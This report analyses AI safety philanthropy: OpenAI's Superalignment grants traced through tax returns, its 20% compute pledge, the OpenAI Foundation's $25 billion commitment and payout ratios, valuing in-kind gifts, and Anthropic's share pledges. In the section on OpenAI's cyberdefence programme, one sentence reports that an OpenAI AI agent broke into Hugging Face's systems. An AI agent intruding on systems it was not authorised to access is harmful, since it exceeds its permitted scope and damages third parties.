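In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. That December, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, jointly offered $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students could apply for one-year fellowships worth $150,000. Applications closed in February 2024.

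OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 lists no grants labelled "Superalignment", as expected given the dates. The 2024 return lists 14 such entries, for 13 institutions.

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 |
| University of California, Berkeley | $950,000 |
| Stanford University | $524,000 |
| Harvard University | $518,000 |
| Princeton University | $420,000 |
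| University of Michigan (two grants) | $272,000 |
| EleutherAI | $250,000 |
| Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | $230,000 |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 |
| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 |
| Cornell University | $150,000 |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 |
| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 |
| Total | $4,927,000 |

The entries add up to 49% of the announced $10 million. The public copy of the return prints the list twice, so adding up every line gives $9.85 million and makes it look as if OpenAI paid almost the whole amount.

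The other $5.1 million may have been paid in ways that these returns don't show. OpenAI could have paid more instalments in 2025, and it has until mid-November 2026 to file its return for that year. Its for-profit company could also have paid some recipients directly. The 2024 return lists no grants to individuals or to anyone abroad, so any awards to independent or foreign researchers must have come in another year or from another part of OpenAI. Students may have received fellowships through their universities, since Cornell and Pennsylvania each received exactly $150,000. Half of each fellowship was for computing and research costs, and any of that given as credits for OpenAI's own models would not appear among the cash grants.

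Another possibility is that OpenAI never awarded the full $10 million. If so, a lack of cash is unlikely to be the reason, because the nonprofit ended 2024 with $14.0 million in net assets.

A smaller programme shows that the returns can account for a pledge in full. In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public help decide what rules AI systems should follow. The entries in the 2023 return that appear to belong to this programme total about $1.18 million, slightly more than the $1 million announced. They include $326,046 for recipients in Europe and East Asia and $106,000 for an individual in the United States. OpenAI's nonprofit could therefore pay foreign and individual recipients in 2023, although it reported no such grants in 2024.

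The returns also leave it unclear who paid for the Fast Grants. The nonprofit received $5,023,159 in contributions in 2023, up from $1,611 the year before, and the public copy withholds the donor's name. If this was Schmidt's share of the programme, it would have covered every Superalignment grant in the table, and the traceable awards would have cost OpenAI nothing. This is a guess based on the amount and timing, which the grant lists of Schmidt's foundations might confirm if he gave through one of them.

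### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on keeping AI systems under human control. Its funding has grown from £15 million to more than £27 million. Manifund lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the backers, alongside Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

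When OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, the British government put OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the pool. That is at least one exception to Manifund's report that nobody has published how much each backer gave. The amounts from Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS are harder to establish. AWS offered cloud computing credits, so its support is at least partly in kind. The pool also includes public money, which isn't philanthropy.

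In the same February announcement, the government awarded the project's first grants, to 60 research projects. The project had started committing money within seven months of its launch. The number of awards doesn't show how much researchers have received, though, and nobody can calculate a disbursement ratio for Anthropic or Microsoft without knowing what each promised.

A database could also count the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's contribution three times: as gifts from its donors, as its payment into the pool and as the project's grants to researchers. A comparison of company pledges should list the £27 million once, as a pooled total, and credit only OpenAI's £5.6 million to a particular company.

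### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team staff and computing power, saying it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over the next four years. OpenAI kept control of the resources, so this wasn't philanthropy, but the case is useful because any pledge of computing power can be vague in the same ways.

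The wording specified the pledge's purpose, its period and the total from which the 20% would be calculated. "To date" meant the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the amount promised would not grow as the company bought more. But OpenAI didn't explain whether "secured" included chips it had ordered but not received, how it would spread the 20% over four years, or what work would count towards it.

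Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023. It could have kept the promise by giving the team 20,000 chips, or 20%, for all four years. It could also have counted one year's use of 20,000 chips as the total, then either spread that over four years, an average of 5,000 chips at a time, or held most of it back until the final year. If OpenAI had a million chips by 2027, safety research would get 2% of them under the first reading and an average of 0.5% under the second, while a reader who remembered only "20%" would expect 200,000 chips.

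In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Someone from the team told TechCrunch that OpenAI had often refused requests for even a fraction of the promised 20%. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly refused it chips and that it had never received close to 20%. They also said it was unclear how the 20% was supposed to be calculated.

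Most of these people were anonymous, and some may have left on bad terms. Leike, writing under his own name, also said the team was short of computing power, though his post gave no percentage. The refusals don't prove that OpenAI broke its promise as written, because only ten of the 48 months had passed and OpenAI had never committed to an even schedule. But researchers can't plan their work around computing power that might not arrive until the fourth year.

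Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had "a lot more to do". After US senators asked about the pledge that summer, Altman restated it as a commitment of at least 20% of computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the senators that the promise had always covered the whole company, not a single team.

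The 2023 announcement gives Kwon's reading some support, because the sentence that mentions the four-year period refers to a research problem and doesn't name the team. But another sentence announced the new team and the 20% together, so the team's members had good reason to think the computing power was for them.

Altman's version could be more generous than the original, because it omitted the words "to date" and so might apply to everything OpenAI bought later. It is also much easier to satisfy, because "safety efforts" could include filtering harmful requests and testing products before release, which OpenAI would have to do anyway to sell its products. To show that the pledge had led to additional research, OpenAI would need to publish the computing power it used for each kind of safety work before and after July 2023. Neither Altman's post nor Kwon's reply included a figure for how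 much computing power the Superalignment team had received.

### Three values for one gift

The dollar value of an in-kind pledge can vary several-fold depending on the price used.

Suppose a company gives a university one million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip used for one hour). The company's list price is $4 an hour, but other suppliers rent out similar chips for $2.50. Running each chip costs the company $1 an hour, including electricity and wear. The last column shows what happens if the company charges a subsidised $1 an hour instead of giving the time away.

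| Price used | Price per chip-hour | Value if free | Value if the university pays $1 an hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| List price | $4.00 | $4.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Market price | $2.50 | $2.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Cost to the company | $1.00 | $1.0 million | $0 |

A company could announce the gift as $4 million even though it costs only $1 million to provide. With the subsidy, the company could announce $3 million and lose nothing, because the university's $1 million payment would cover its costs. The university would still benefit, since it would otherwise pay $2.5 million for the same computing time.

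The market price is the best one to use when adding a gift to cash grants, because the university would otherwise have to pay it. US accounting rules also generally require a nonprofit to record a gift in kind at fair value, which is roughly its market price. But the market price overstates the gift's value to the university if it would have bought only 400,000 chip-hours, because the remaining 600,000 are worth less to it than that price.

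The cost to the company is a better guide to how much it gives up, but this cost depends on how it would otherwise have used the chips. If they would have sat idle, donating the time costs little more than the electricity. If customers were waiting to rent them at $2.50 an hour, the company loses that income.

The price can also distort a disbursement ratio. If the university uses 600,000 of its free chip-hours, it has received 60% of the gift. But at the market price those hours are worth $1.5 million, only 38% of the announced $4 million. Counting chip-hours avoids this problem if the company specified the type of chip.

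Announcements often combine in-kind support with cash, which makes even this adjustment impossible. In its 2023 tax return, OpenAI reports that its for-profit companies provided "over $15M" in grants and credits for using its models. The return doesn't show how much of the total was credits or how OpenAI priced them. The nonprofit itself made $2.6 million in cash grants that year.

### OpenAI's $1 billion for cyberdefence

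On 3 September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its AI cybersecurity tools, training and technical support. The programme, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, is for organisations that run essential services. According to *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, it would start with US water utilities, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community banks and nonprofits. OpenAI planned to extend it to partner countries within weeks.

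The sum is almost 100 times the cash grants that OpenAI's nonprofit reported for 2023 and 2024 combined, but the two can't be compared directly. "Subsidised" implies that users may pay something, so the $1 billion could be either the full price of what they receive or only the discount. The report doesn't state the period or how OpenAI calculated the value. If OpenAI counted the discount from its list price, and its prices and costs were in the same proportions as in the example, the pledge would be worth $500 million at market prices and OpenAI would break even. The real proportions are unknown, and training and technical support would require staff time, which OpenAI can't provide as cheaply as software.

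Some of the support may also replace ordinary marketing. Software companies often offer discounts to win future paying customers, and a water utility that builds its defences around OpenAI's tools may become one when the subsidy ends. To judge how much of the support is additional, an outsider would need to know what OpenAI charged similar organisations before September and whether the subsidised users would have paid that price.

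The announcement came at a difficult time for OpenAI, which may have wanted better publicity. In July one of its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. There was also a practical reason for the timing. OpenAI released Astra, its most capable model, on the same day, and the week before, more than 100 companies had warned that little time was left to strengthen defences against AI-driven attacks. Defensive tools are more useful to a utility before such attacks become common.

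The pledge will be easier to judge if OpenAI publishes how many organisations use the tools, how much they use them and what they pay. Sign-ups alone would not be enough, because a small-town utility might accept a subsidised account but have nobody with time to learn the software. The smallest organisations may therefore need training and technical support more than access, but the $1 billion total doesn't show how much of this help OpenAI will provide.

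### Nvidia's $250 million for UK research

In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for research in the UK, which would be $50 million a year if delivered evenly. The pledge was less than a month old on 1 November 2026, so neither ratio would be informative yet.

The phrase "valued at" does not specify which price Nvidia used. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, has been above 70% in recent years. If the $250 million is the normal selling price of its own hardware, that hardware could cost Nvidia less than $75 million to provide. But if Nvidia has to rent the computing power from a cloud provider, its cost could be much closer to $250 million.

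The price of computing power can also change a great deal over the five years. Suppose it starts at $5 per chip-hour, so that $250 million buys 50 million chip-hours, enough to run about 1,140 chips continuously for five years. If the price later falls to $2.50, each remaining dollar of a pledge fixed in dollars would buy twice as much computing. Under a pledge fixed at 50 million chip-hours, researchers would get no extra computing, and the remaining hours would be worth half as much as Nvidia announced. Researchers therefore need to know whether Nvidia owes them a sum of money or an amount of computing.

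They also need to know which research qualifies. A gift for UK research in general could go to climate models or drug discovery, so a total for AI safety should include only the part of the $250 million that safety researchers use, valued at the market price when they use it. The institutions that receive the computing time could publish the chip-hours each project used and the type of chip.

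## The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment

In October 2025 OpenAI's nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its term for helping society withstand the risks of AI. The sum is 25 times the amount pledged at OpenAI's founding in 2015. The commitment has a visible source of funds, since the Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Eleven months later the Foundation had reportedly paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes. By early December 2026, no list of its AI resilience grants had been found.

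### From $7.6 million to $25 billion

OpenAI's nonprofit was a small grantmaker before 2025. In 2024 it received $4,433 in contributions and gave away $7.6 million, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). About 78% of the $7.6 million went to AI safety, through the AI Safety Fund and the Superalignment grants.

In July 2025 OpenAI promised $50 million for a different purpose, supporting community organisations, through what became the People-First AI Fund. It announced the $25 billion commitment in October, when it completed a restructuring that made it easier for the company and its investors to profit. The nonprofit received a 26% stake in the business, worth about $130 billion by OpenAI's estimate, and its board kept control. OpenAI gave no time frame for spending the $25 billion, and Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range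 of Nonprofits* (2025) reports that the Foundation still hadn't given one in early December.

The first grants under the new name went to 208 US nonprofits that December, for work such as technology training for young people and mental health support for veterans. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) called the grants OpenAI's largest outside philanthropic commitment to date. OpenAI had announced the $25 billion only weeks before, so that description only makes sense if a commitment needs named recipients.

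The Foundation's grants for 2025 came to about $41 million, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Even allowing for rounding, the community grants leave only about $1 million of that for everything else, so AI safety's share of the nonprofit's giving fell from 78% to almost nothing in a year. About half of the Superalignment grants, worth $5.1 million, don't appear in the nonprofit's returns for 2023 and 2024. Given the 2025 total, the nonprofit can't have paid much of that money in 2025 either.

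On 24 March 2026 the Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over the next year. An expectation is weaker than a promise, and "invest" could cover more than grants. Press reports made the statement firmer. WTOP News wrote that the Foundation had "pledged" to grant $1 billion, and Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) gave the period as "this year", which would end in December instead of the following March.

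The $25 billion is for curing diseases and AI resilience, while the $1 billion also covers jobs and community programmes. A grant to a local arts group therefore counts towards the $1 billion but not the $25 billion. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* described the $1 billion as an early tranche of the $25 billion, but Taylor wrote only that it "includes early investments" towards the larger sum.

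### Why $167 billion in shares is not $167 billion in cash

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported on the Foundation's 2025 tax return, which it had obtained. At the end of 2025 the Foundation held OpenAI shares worth about $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, a total of $167 billion. That made it the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report.

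The share rights are harder to turn into cash than the shares, because the Foundation would first have to convert them into shares and then find a buyer. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) describes the rights as warrants, which let the holder obtain shares later on set terms.

The shares are also hard to sell, because OpenAI is not listed on a stock exchange. Its valuation comes from the price investors pay for a small part of the company in each funding round. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and $1.25 trillion in November, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. A quarter of the company is worth about $310 billion at the November price, but the increase gave the Foundation no cash.

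New funding rounds also reduce the Foundation's percentage. If OpenAI issues new shares that make up 10% of the enlarged company, a 26% stake shrinks to 23.4%. The stake may still gain value if the share price rises, but multiplying the latest valuation by the original 26% overstates its value.

The Foundation can raise cash by selling shares privately, borrowing against them or waiting for OpenAI's stock market listing, which investors expect in 2027. The company could also give it money. The Foundation must have already used a source like these, because it had only $14.0 million in net assets at the end of 2024 and then made $41 million in grants. Its full 2025 tax return, Form 990, should help show where the money came from, since the form lists contributions separately from gains from asset sales.

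The commitment still has firmer backing than an individual donor's pledge. A donor who loses interest can keep the money, as Musk did with most of what he had offered OpenAI. The Foundation is a charity and owns its stake, so it eventually has to use it for charitable purposes. The commitment was also 15% of the stake's value at the end of 2025, so OpenAI's share price could fall a long way before the Foundation was unable to pay. But the Foundation decides when to spend the money and on what, and no research group has a claim to any of the $25 billion until it has a grant agreement.

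### What the Foundation had announced, approved and paid

The Foundation had announced $815 million in funding, approved more than $750 million in grants and paid nearly $200 million, according to figures attributed to an Inside Philanthropy article of 29 September 2026. These figures are second-hand, but the Foundation's announcements allow a partial check of the $815 million. The table lists the sums announced after Taylor's March statement, in millions of dollars.

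| Programme | Announced in 2026 | Amount | Within the $25 billion? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Last grants of the first People-First AI Fund | after March | 9.5 | No |
| Alzheimer's research | April | 100 | Yes |
| Jobs and the economy | May | 250 | Unclear |
| AI resilience grants being finalised | June | 130 or more | Yes |
| Public health data | September | 125 or more | Yes |
| Second People-First AI Fund | by July | 50 | No |
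| Total | | about 665 | |

The $250 million figure for jobs comes from La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026). It covers a whole programme, and the Foundation may not have chosen all the recipients yet. The health data grants are further along. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) names some recipients, including OpenADMET, which will build open datasets on how the body absorbs drugs.

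The $665 million is about $150 million less than the reported total of $815 million. In August and September, the Foundation also announced programmes on civil society, forecasting for small farmers and voice technology, and their budgets may account for the difference. The reported total is therefore plausible, but this check can't confirm the figures for approvals and payments.

If those figures are right, the Foundation's measured progress on 29 September depends heavily on the figure used. Just under 52% of the year that began on 24 March had passed by then, so an even schedule would have required $518 million.

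| Compared with | Approved: $750 million | Paid: $200 million |
|---|---:|---:|
| The $25 billion commitment | 3% | 0.8% |
| The $1 billion goal | 75% | 20% |
| The $1 billion goal on an even one-year schedule | 145% | 39% |

The Foundation reportedly counts a grant towards the $1 billion once it has approved the agreement. It was well ahead of schedule by that measure, but well behind by payments. Multi-year grants can explain a gap this large. If every approved grant ran for three years and the Foundation paid a third of each at the start, it would have paid $250 million, not much more than the reported figure. A few agreements still waiting for a first payment would explain the difference.

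The 39% also depends on reading "over the next year" as twelve months. If the Foundation had meant to finish by 31 December, as Observer's wording implies, 67% of the period would have passed and the schedule-adjusted ratio would be 30%.

The $25 billion commitment has no end date, so it has no schedule-adjusted ratio. If it were spread evenly over ten years, about $2.3 billion would have been due after the first eleven months, and payments of $200 million would be 9% of that. At $1 billion a year, the commitment would take 25 years, and the same payments would be 22% of the amount due. Even the 0.8% in the table may be too high, because some of the $200 million probably went to community groups or other work outside the $25 billion.

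### The December totals

In its coverage of the tax return, 凤凰网 gives newer totals, reporting that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and had paid out hundreds of millions of dollars.

These totals can't come from the return, which covers only 2025, although 新浪网's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* (2026) attributes them to it. 凤凰网 doesn't name a source, but gives the totals just after a statement by a Foundation spokesperson. The Foundation is the most likely source, because few others would know its total approvals. If so, these are unaudited figures from an organisation reporting on its own goal. The public can't check them against a tax return until the Foundation files for 2026, which could be as late as November 2027.

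If the totals are accurate, the Foundation approved its first $1 billion almost four months early. The totals also fit the September figures, since they imply about $250 million more in approvals over about two months, close to the earlier monthly rate.

The payment total, "hundreds of millions", is too vague to give a useful ratio. On an even schedule, the Foundation would have paid about $700 million by 4 December. The actual total could be $300 million, which is 43% of that amount, or $600 million, which is 86%.

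### How much is for AI safety

The money relevant to AI safety is in the Foundation's AI resilience programme, only part of which deals with AI systems that behave dangerously. The Foundation's grants for Alzheimer's research may do a great deal of good, but they are not AI safety philanthropy.

In March, Taylor listed three initial areas for the programme: the effects of AI on children, biosecurity and the safety of AI models. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, added cybersecurity in June. He runs the programme and is a co-founder of OpenAI. His post describes four kinds of work:

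- Bio-resilience covers ways to prevent, detect and respond to engineered pandemics, such as better protective equipment and cleaner indoor air.
- Cyber-resilience is mainly help for important organisations that can't afford strong defences against AI-assisted attacks.
- AI model safety includes independent testing of AI systems and research on keeping them truthful, reliable and under human control.
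- The work on young people begins with research into how AI affects their learning, relationships and development.

Zaremba also describes AI's economic effects as part of the wider resilience agenda, although the Foundation runs its work on them as a separate programme. It is therefore unclear whether the $250 million for jobs counts towards the $25 billion. If it does, the Foundation could meet much of its resilience commitment with economic research and support for workers.

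In June the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants. Zaremba didn't say how it would divide the money between the four areas. If each received an equal share, model safety would get about $33 million, or 3% of the $1 billion goal. Adding biosecurity and cybersecurity would raise the total to about $98 million, or 10%. Even if all $130 million went to model safety, that would be 13% of the goal. The Foundation may have approved more resilience grants since June.

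Zaremba promised to share the grants publicly "soon", but Manifund found that the Foundation had not published a list by 1 November. On 5 November, the ten latest posts on the OpenAI Foundation website covered cities, farmers, health data, voice technology and community groups, and none had a title announcing resilience grants. Manifund estimates that the Foundation will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026. The estimate is almost twice the only figure the Foundation has given for the whole programme, and no published grants support it.

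The People-First AI Fund shows that the Foundation can publish a list of grant recipients quickly. Applications for the fund's second round closed on 15 July, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026). Eleven weeks later, the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) named 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C., that would share $50 million. The first fund also reached its announced total of $50 million, after the Foundation added $9.5 million in grants to the original $40.5 million, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

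There are legitimate reasons to take longer to disclose the resilience grants. Announcing a grant to protect a water company's computers could draw attention to their weaknesses, and some biosecurity work is sensitive. Recipients may also want to make their own announcements. But these reasons are less convincing for studies of how children use chatbots, and the Foundation could publish a total for each area without naming recipients.

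Until it does, outsiders may also struggle to separate its grants from the company's. In August the Slovak news site Teraz.sk reported that OpenAI would support research to prevent the use of AI in making biological weapons (*OpenAI podporí výskum proti zneužitiu AI na výrobu biologických zbraní*, 2026). The headline names only "OpenAI", which could mean either the Foundation or the company. The money may be part of the $130 million if the Foundation is the funder, but it does not belong in the Foundation's total if the company is.

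Manifund reports that the OpenAI Foundation has no application process for AI safety work, so research groups have to wait for the Foundation's staff to contact them. Community groups could apply through an open call with a published deadline.

### Whether it should spend faster

Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, called the OpenAI Foundation's first $40.5 million "an embarrassingly small amount of money to commit to nonprofits", according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. The amount was about 0.03% of the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI at the time. Other critics reportedly want the OpenAI Foundation to spend tens of billions of dollars a year.

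US law doesn't appear to require anything close to that. The Foundation has not been filing as a private foundation (its 2024 return was a Form 990, not a Form 990-PF), so the payout rule for private foundations does not apply to it unless its status has changed since. If the rule did apply to the whole $167 billion, the Foundation would have to distribute about $8.4 billion a year, more than eight times its current goal. It might argue for a lower figure, because the rule excludes assets used directly for a foundation's mission and it could say that it uses its controlling stake that way.

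The difficulty of selling shares is a good reason for the Foundation not to spend tens of billions of dollars a year. OpenAI hoped to raise up to $30 billion in its November round at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but raised $15 billion at $1.25 trillion. If the Foundation had tried to sell $20 billion of shares at the same time, it would have competed with the company for the same investors and probably lowered the price. OpenAI also needed the money after an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. The company therefore has a reason to want the Foundation to keep its shares, whether or not this is best for the Foundation's charitable work.

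But this doesn't explain why the Foundation had paid only about $200 million by September. Investors put $122 billion into OpenAI in March. If the Foundation had also offered them $5 billion of its OpenAI shares, the total on sale would have risen by about 4%. Unless the terms of its stake prevented such a sale, the Foundation could have raised several times its $1 billion goal.

Waiting has also been profitable so far. After adjusting for the money that new investors put in, OpenAI's share price roughly doubled between October 2025 and November 2026. If the Foundation had sold $10 billion of shares in October 2025 and spent the money, it would have given up shares later worth about $20 billion. A larger stake could eventually pay for more research.

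This argument is weaker for AI safety than for most causes. If the danger comes within a few years, research that starts in 2035 may be too late, however much money is available by then. Zaremba writes that AI resilience is evolving "in a matter of years", while fire safety took millennia. Keeping almost all the money in one company is also risky, because a crisis in the AI industry could reduce the Foundation's wealth just when it most needs to spend.

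The Foundation also needs staff before it can spend well. When it made the $25 billion commitment, it had not announced anyone to lead the resilience work. It named Zaremba five months later, while still looking for an executive director. In August it described the resilience team as "still small". By November Manifund could find three named members: Zaremba, Divya Siddarth and Dan Wattendorf, the head of bio-resilience. The Foundation was then hiring for 15 roles, including a programme officer for AI model safety.

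Differences in experience may explain why health grants appeared first. Jacob Trefethen, who leads the health programme, had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving. Zaremba had spent more than a decade at OpenAI, where he worked on robotics and on what became its reasoning models, according to Sources' *OpenAI’s quiet co-founder steps out*. He knows the technology well, but grantmaking requires different skills.

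A shortage of staff is a reasonable explanation for a slow first year, but for a funder this rich it is a weaker one after that. The Foundation has recruited from other funders. Trefethen came from Coefficient, and the head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme joined in July. The field gains little if its largest funders hire experienced grantmakers from one another, so the Foundation would add more by training new ones. It could also give to existing funds, which would put the money to use sooner.

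La Nación reported in October that the Foundation had not released detailed plans for its wealth. A spending schedule would help research groups even if the spending was slow, because they can't plan around the $25 billion total alone. If they knew, for example, that the resilience programme would spend $200 million in 2027 and $500 million in 2028, they could begin hiring and training people for that work.

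### Whether it is independent of OpenAI

The Foundation's board controls the company, but many of the same people lead both. Taylor chairs both boards. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, also has a role at the Foundation. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) discusses his role in connection with the Foundation's independence. Three of the five senior staff Taylor introduced in March had worked at OpenAI: Zaremba, Anna Makanju and Jeff Arnold.

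The Foundation's wealth creates a conflict of interest even if all these people act in good faith. A 1% fall in the value of its stake would cost it about $1.7 billion on paper, more than the minimum it planned to give in its first year. Its model safety programme is supposed to fund independent tests of AI systems. If a test revealed a serious flaw in an OpenAI model, the Foundation would have paid for work that reduced its own wealth. Coefficient Giving tries to avoid this problem by donating its shares in AI companies to a malaria charity.

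Selling some shares each year would reduce the conflict and provide cash for grants. The Foundation already controls OpenAI with a minority stake, so its control can't depend only on how many shares it owns. The Foundation could also let an outside panel choose who receives its model safety grants, which would make it harder for anyone at OpenAI to steer money away from critics.

The Foundation's close connection to the company can also help safety. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that tax forms don't fully capture how well OpenAI pursues its charitable mission. He thought whether its products serve humanity was as important as how it uses its wealth. If the Foundation's board made OpenAI delay a dangerous model, that might prevent more harm than $1 billion in grants, but it wouldn't appear in any grant database. However, a board that shares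 leaders with the company may be less willing to order such a delay. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also examined the arrangement and approved the restructuring.

In September the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board. He is an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, which returned its FTX grant. His appointment adds safety expertise more clearly than it adds independence, because he used to work at OpenAI. Grants to researchers who have publicly criticised OpenAI would be better evidence of independence than any single appointment, but outsiders can't check for them until the Foundation names its recipients.

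## Pledges of future wealth by Anthropic's founders and staff

Seven co-founders and about half the staff of Anthropic, the OpenAI rival that makes the Claude models, have promised to give away some of their shares, and the company has promised to add more. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. At that price the promises are worth roughly $257 billion, more than 100 times what AI safety funders expected to give in 2026. Little of it can have reached a safety organisation by early December, because most of the shareholders could not yet sell freely.

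### What they have promised

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay on 26 January 2026 that the co-founders had "pledged to donate 80% of our wealth" (NDTV, *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*). They seem to have mentioned the pledge once before, in passing, in a December 2024 video. Amodei gave no deadline and named no recipients. Fortune (2026) presented the pledge as part of his answer to the inequality that AI may cause, so it is not a pledge to AI safety.

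The wording of the pledge also varies. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report on a draft of the company's listing documents, describes a pledge of 80% of the founders' equity rather than their wealth. If a founder sells shares and invests the money elsewhere, a pledge of wealth still covers 80% of the new investments, but a pledge of equity might cover only the Anthropic shares.

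The seven founders together own about 10% of Anthropic, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The 80% they have pledged is worth about $120 billion. The same pledge was worth about $38 billion in February, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, so its value more than tripled in nine months without any new promise from the founders.

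Employees have a separate programme, in which they pledge shares to charities of their choice and Anthropic adds shares of its own. In 2022 the company advertised a match of three shares for every one donated, on up to half of an employee's shares. It reportedly cut this to one for one, on up to a quarter of their shares, for people who joined in 2025 or later. Earlier staff kept the old terms.

Under the old terms, an employee who owns $10 million of shares and pledges the maximum gives $5 million and Anthropic adds $15 million, so charities receive $20 million. Under the new terms, the employee and Anthropic each give $2.5 million, so charities receive $5 million.

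Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September 2026, according to its listing documents. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites an estimate by the technology site TechCrunch that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the match could be worth about $53 billion. Those figures imply an average match of 2.3 to one. If every pledge is matched at either three to one or one to one, about two-thirds of the pledged value is on the older three-to-one terms.

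The company has also committed nearly 850 million shares, 5% of its total, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. UA.News reports that the fund's stake may grow by two percentage points each time Anthropic's valuation rises by more than 50% of its level at the listing. The first increase would come at about $124.50 a share.

The table uses a price of $83 a share for all four promises, so its staff and company figures are lower than TechCrunch's, which are based on an assumed price of about $95.

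| Promise | Value at $83 a share | Who decides where it goes |
|---|---:|---|
| Founders' 80% pledge | $120 billion | Each founder |
| Employees' pledges | $20 billion | Each employee |
| Company match | $46 billion | Follows the employees' choices |
| Public Benefit Fund | $71 billion | Anthropic |
| Total | $257 billion | |

The total is about 17% of the company. Anthropic puts it at "roughly 20 percent", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Pledges made after September may explain some of the difference.

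### What is binding and what is only intended

The founders' $120 billion pledge is the largest but also the weakest because, like a general pledge to "AI safety", it names no charity that could sue for the money. Mentioning the pledge in the listing documents informs investors of the founders' plans but gives no charity a claim.

The most certain part of the pledges is what employees have already moved into donor-advised funds, because those gifts are irrevocable. Nobody has published the total. According to one account, staff sold $5 billion of their own shares in a sale before the listing, up to $10 million each, and had their donor-advised funds sell another $250 million. They reportedly would have sold more of the charitable shares if the rules had allowed it. The account relies partly on private information and doesn't show whether any of the $250 million has reached a working charity.

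Pledges that employees have not yet carried out are less certain, and TechCrunch's estimate depends on staff keeping them. The match gives staff a strong reason to donate, because if an employee on the old terms keeps $1 million, their chosen charities also miss out on $3 million from the company. Anthropic describes the match as an obligation and has set shares aside for it, but the company presumably owes nothing if an employee never donates.

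The Public Benefit Fund is harder to classify. Hürriyet Daily News describes it as a new entity within the company, so moving shares into it doesn't transfer them to an outside recipient. The fund's first announced commitment was $200 million to study AI's effects on workers, about 0.3% of its value at the offer price. Anthropic has also suggested that the fund could make large donations to established nonprofits or payments to particular groups of people. Some of this money may support AI safety, but nothing announced so far requires it to.

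### What has to happen before researchers are paid

Until November, the main obstacle was that employees could sell shares only when Anthropic let them. In a 2025 buyback, for example, people who had worked there for at least two years could sell up to 20% of their holdings, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.

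The listing removed that obstacle but temporarily limited sales. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that most existing shareholders have to wait up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, to sell. The founders and anyone else who owns more than 0.5% of the company have to wait up to 365 days, until November 2027. Exceptions cover about 3.6 billion shares. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day.

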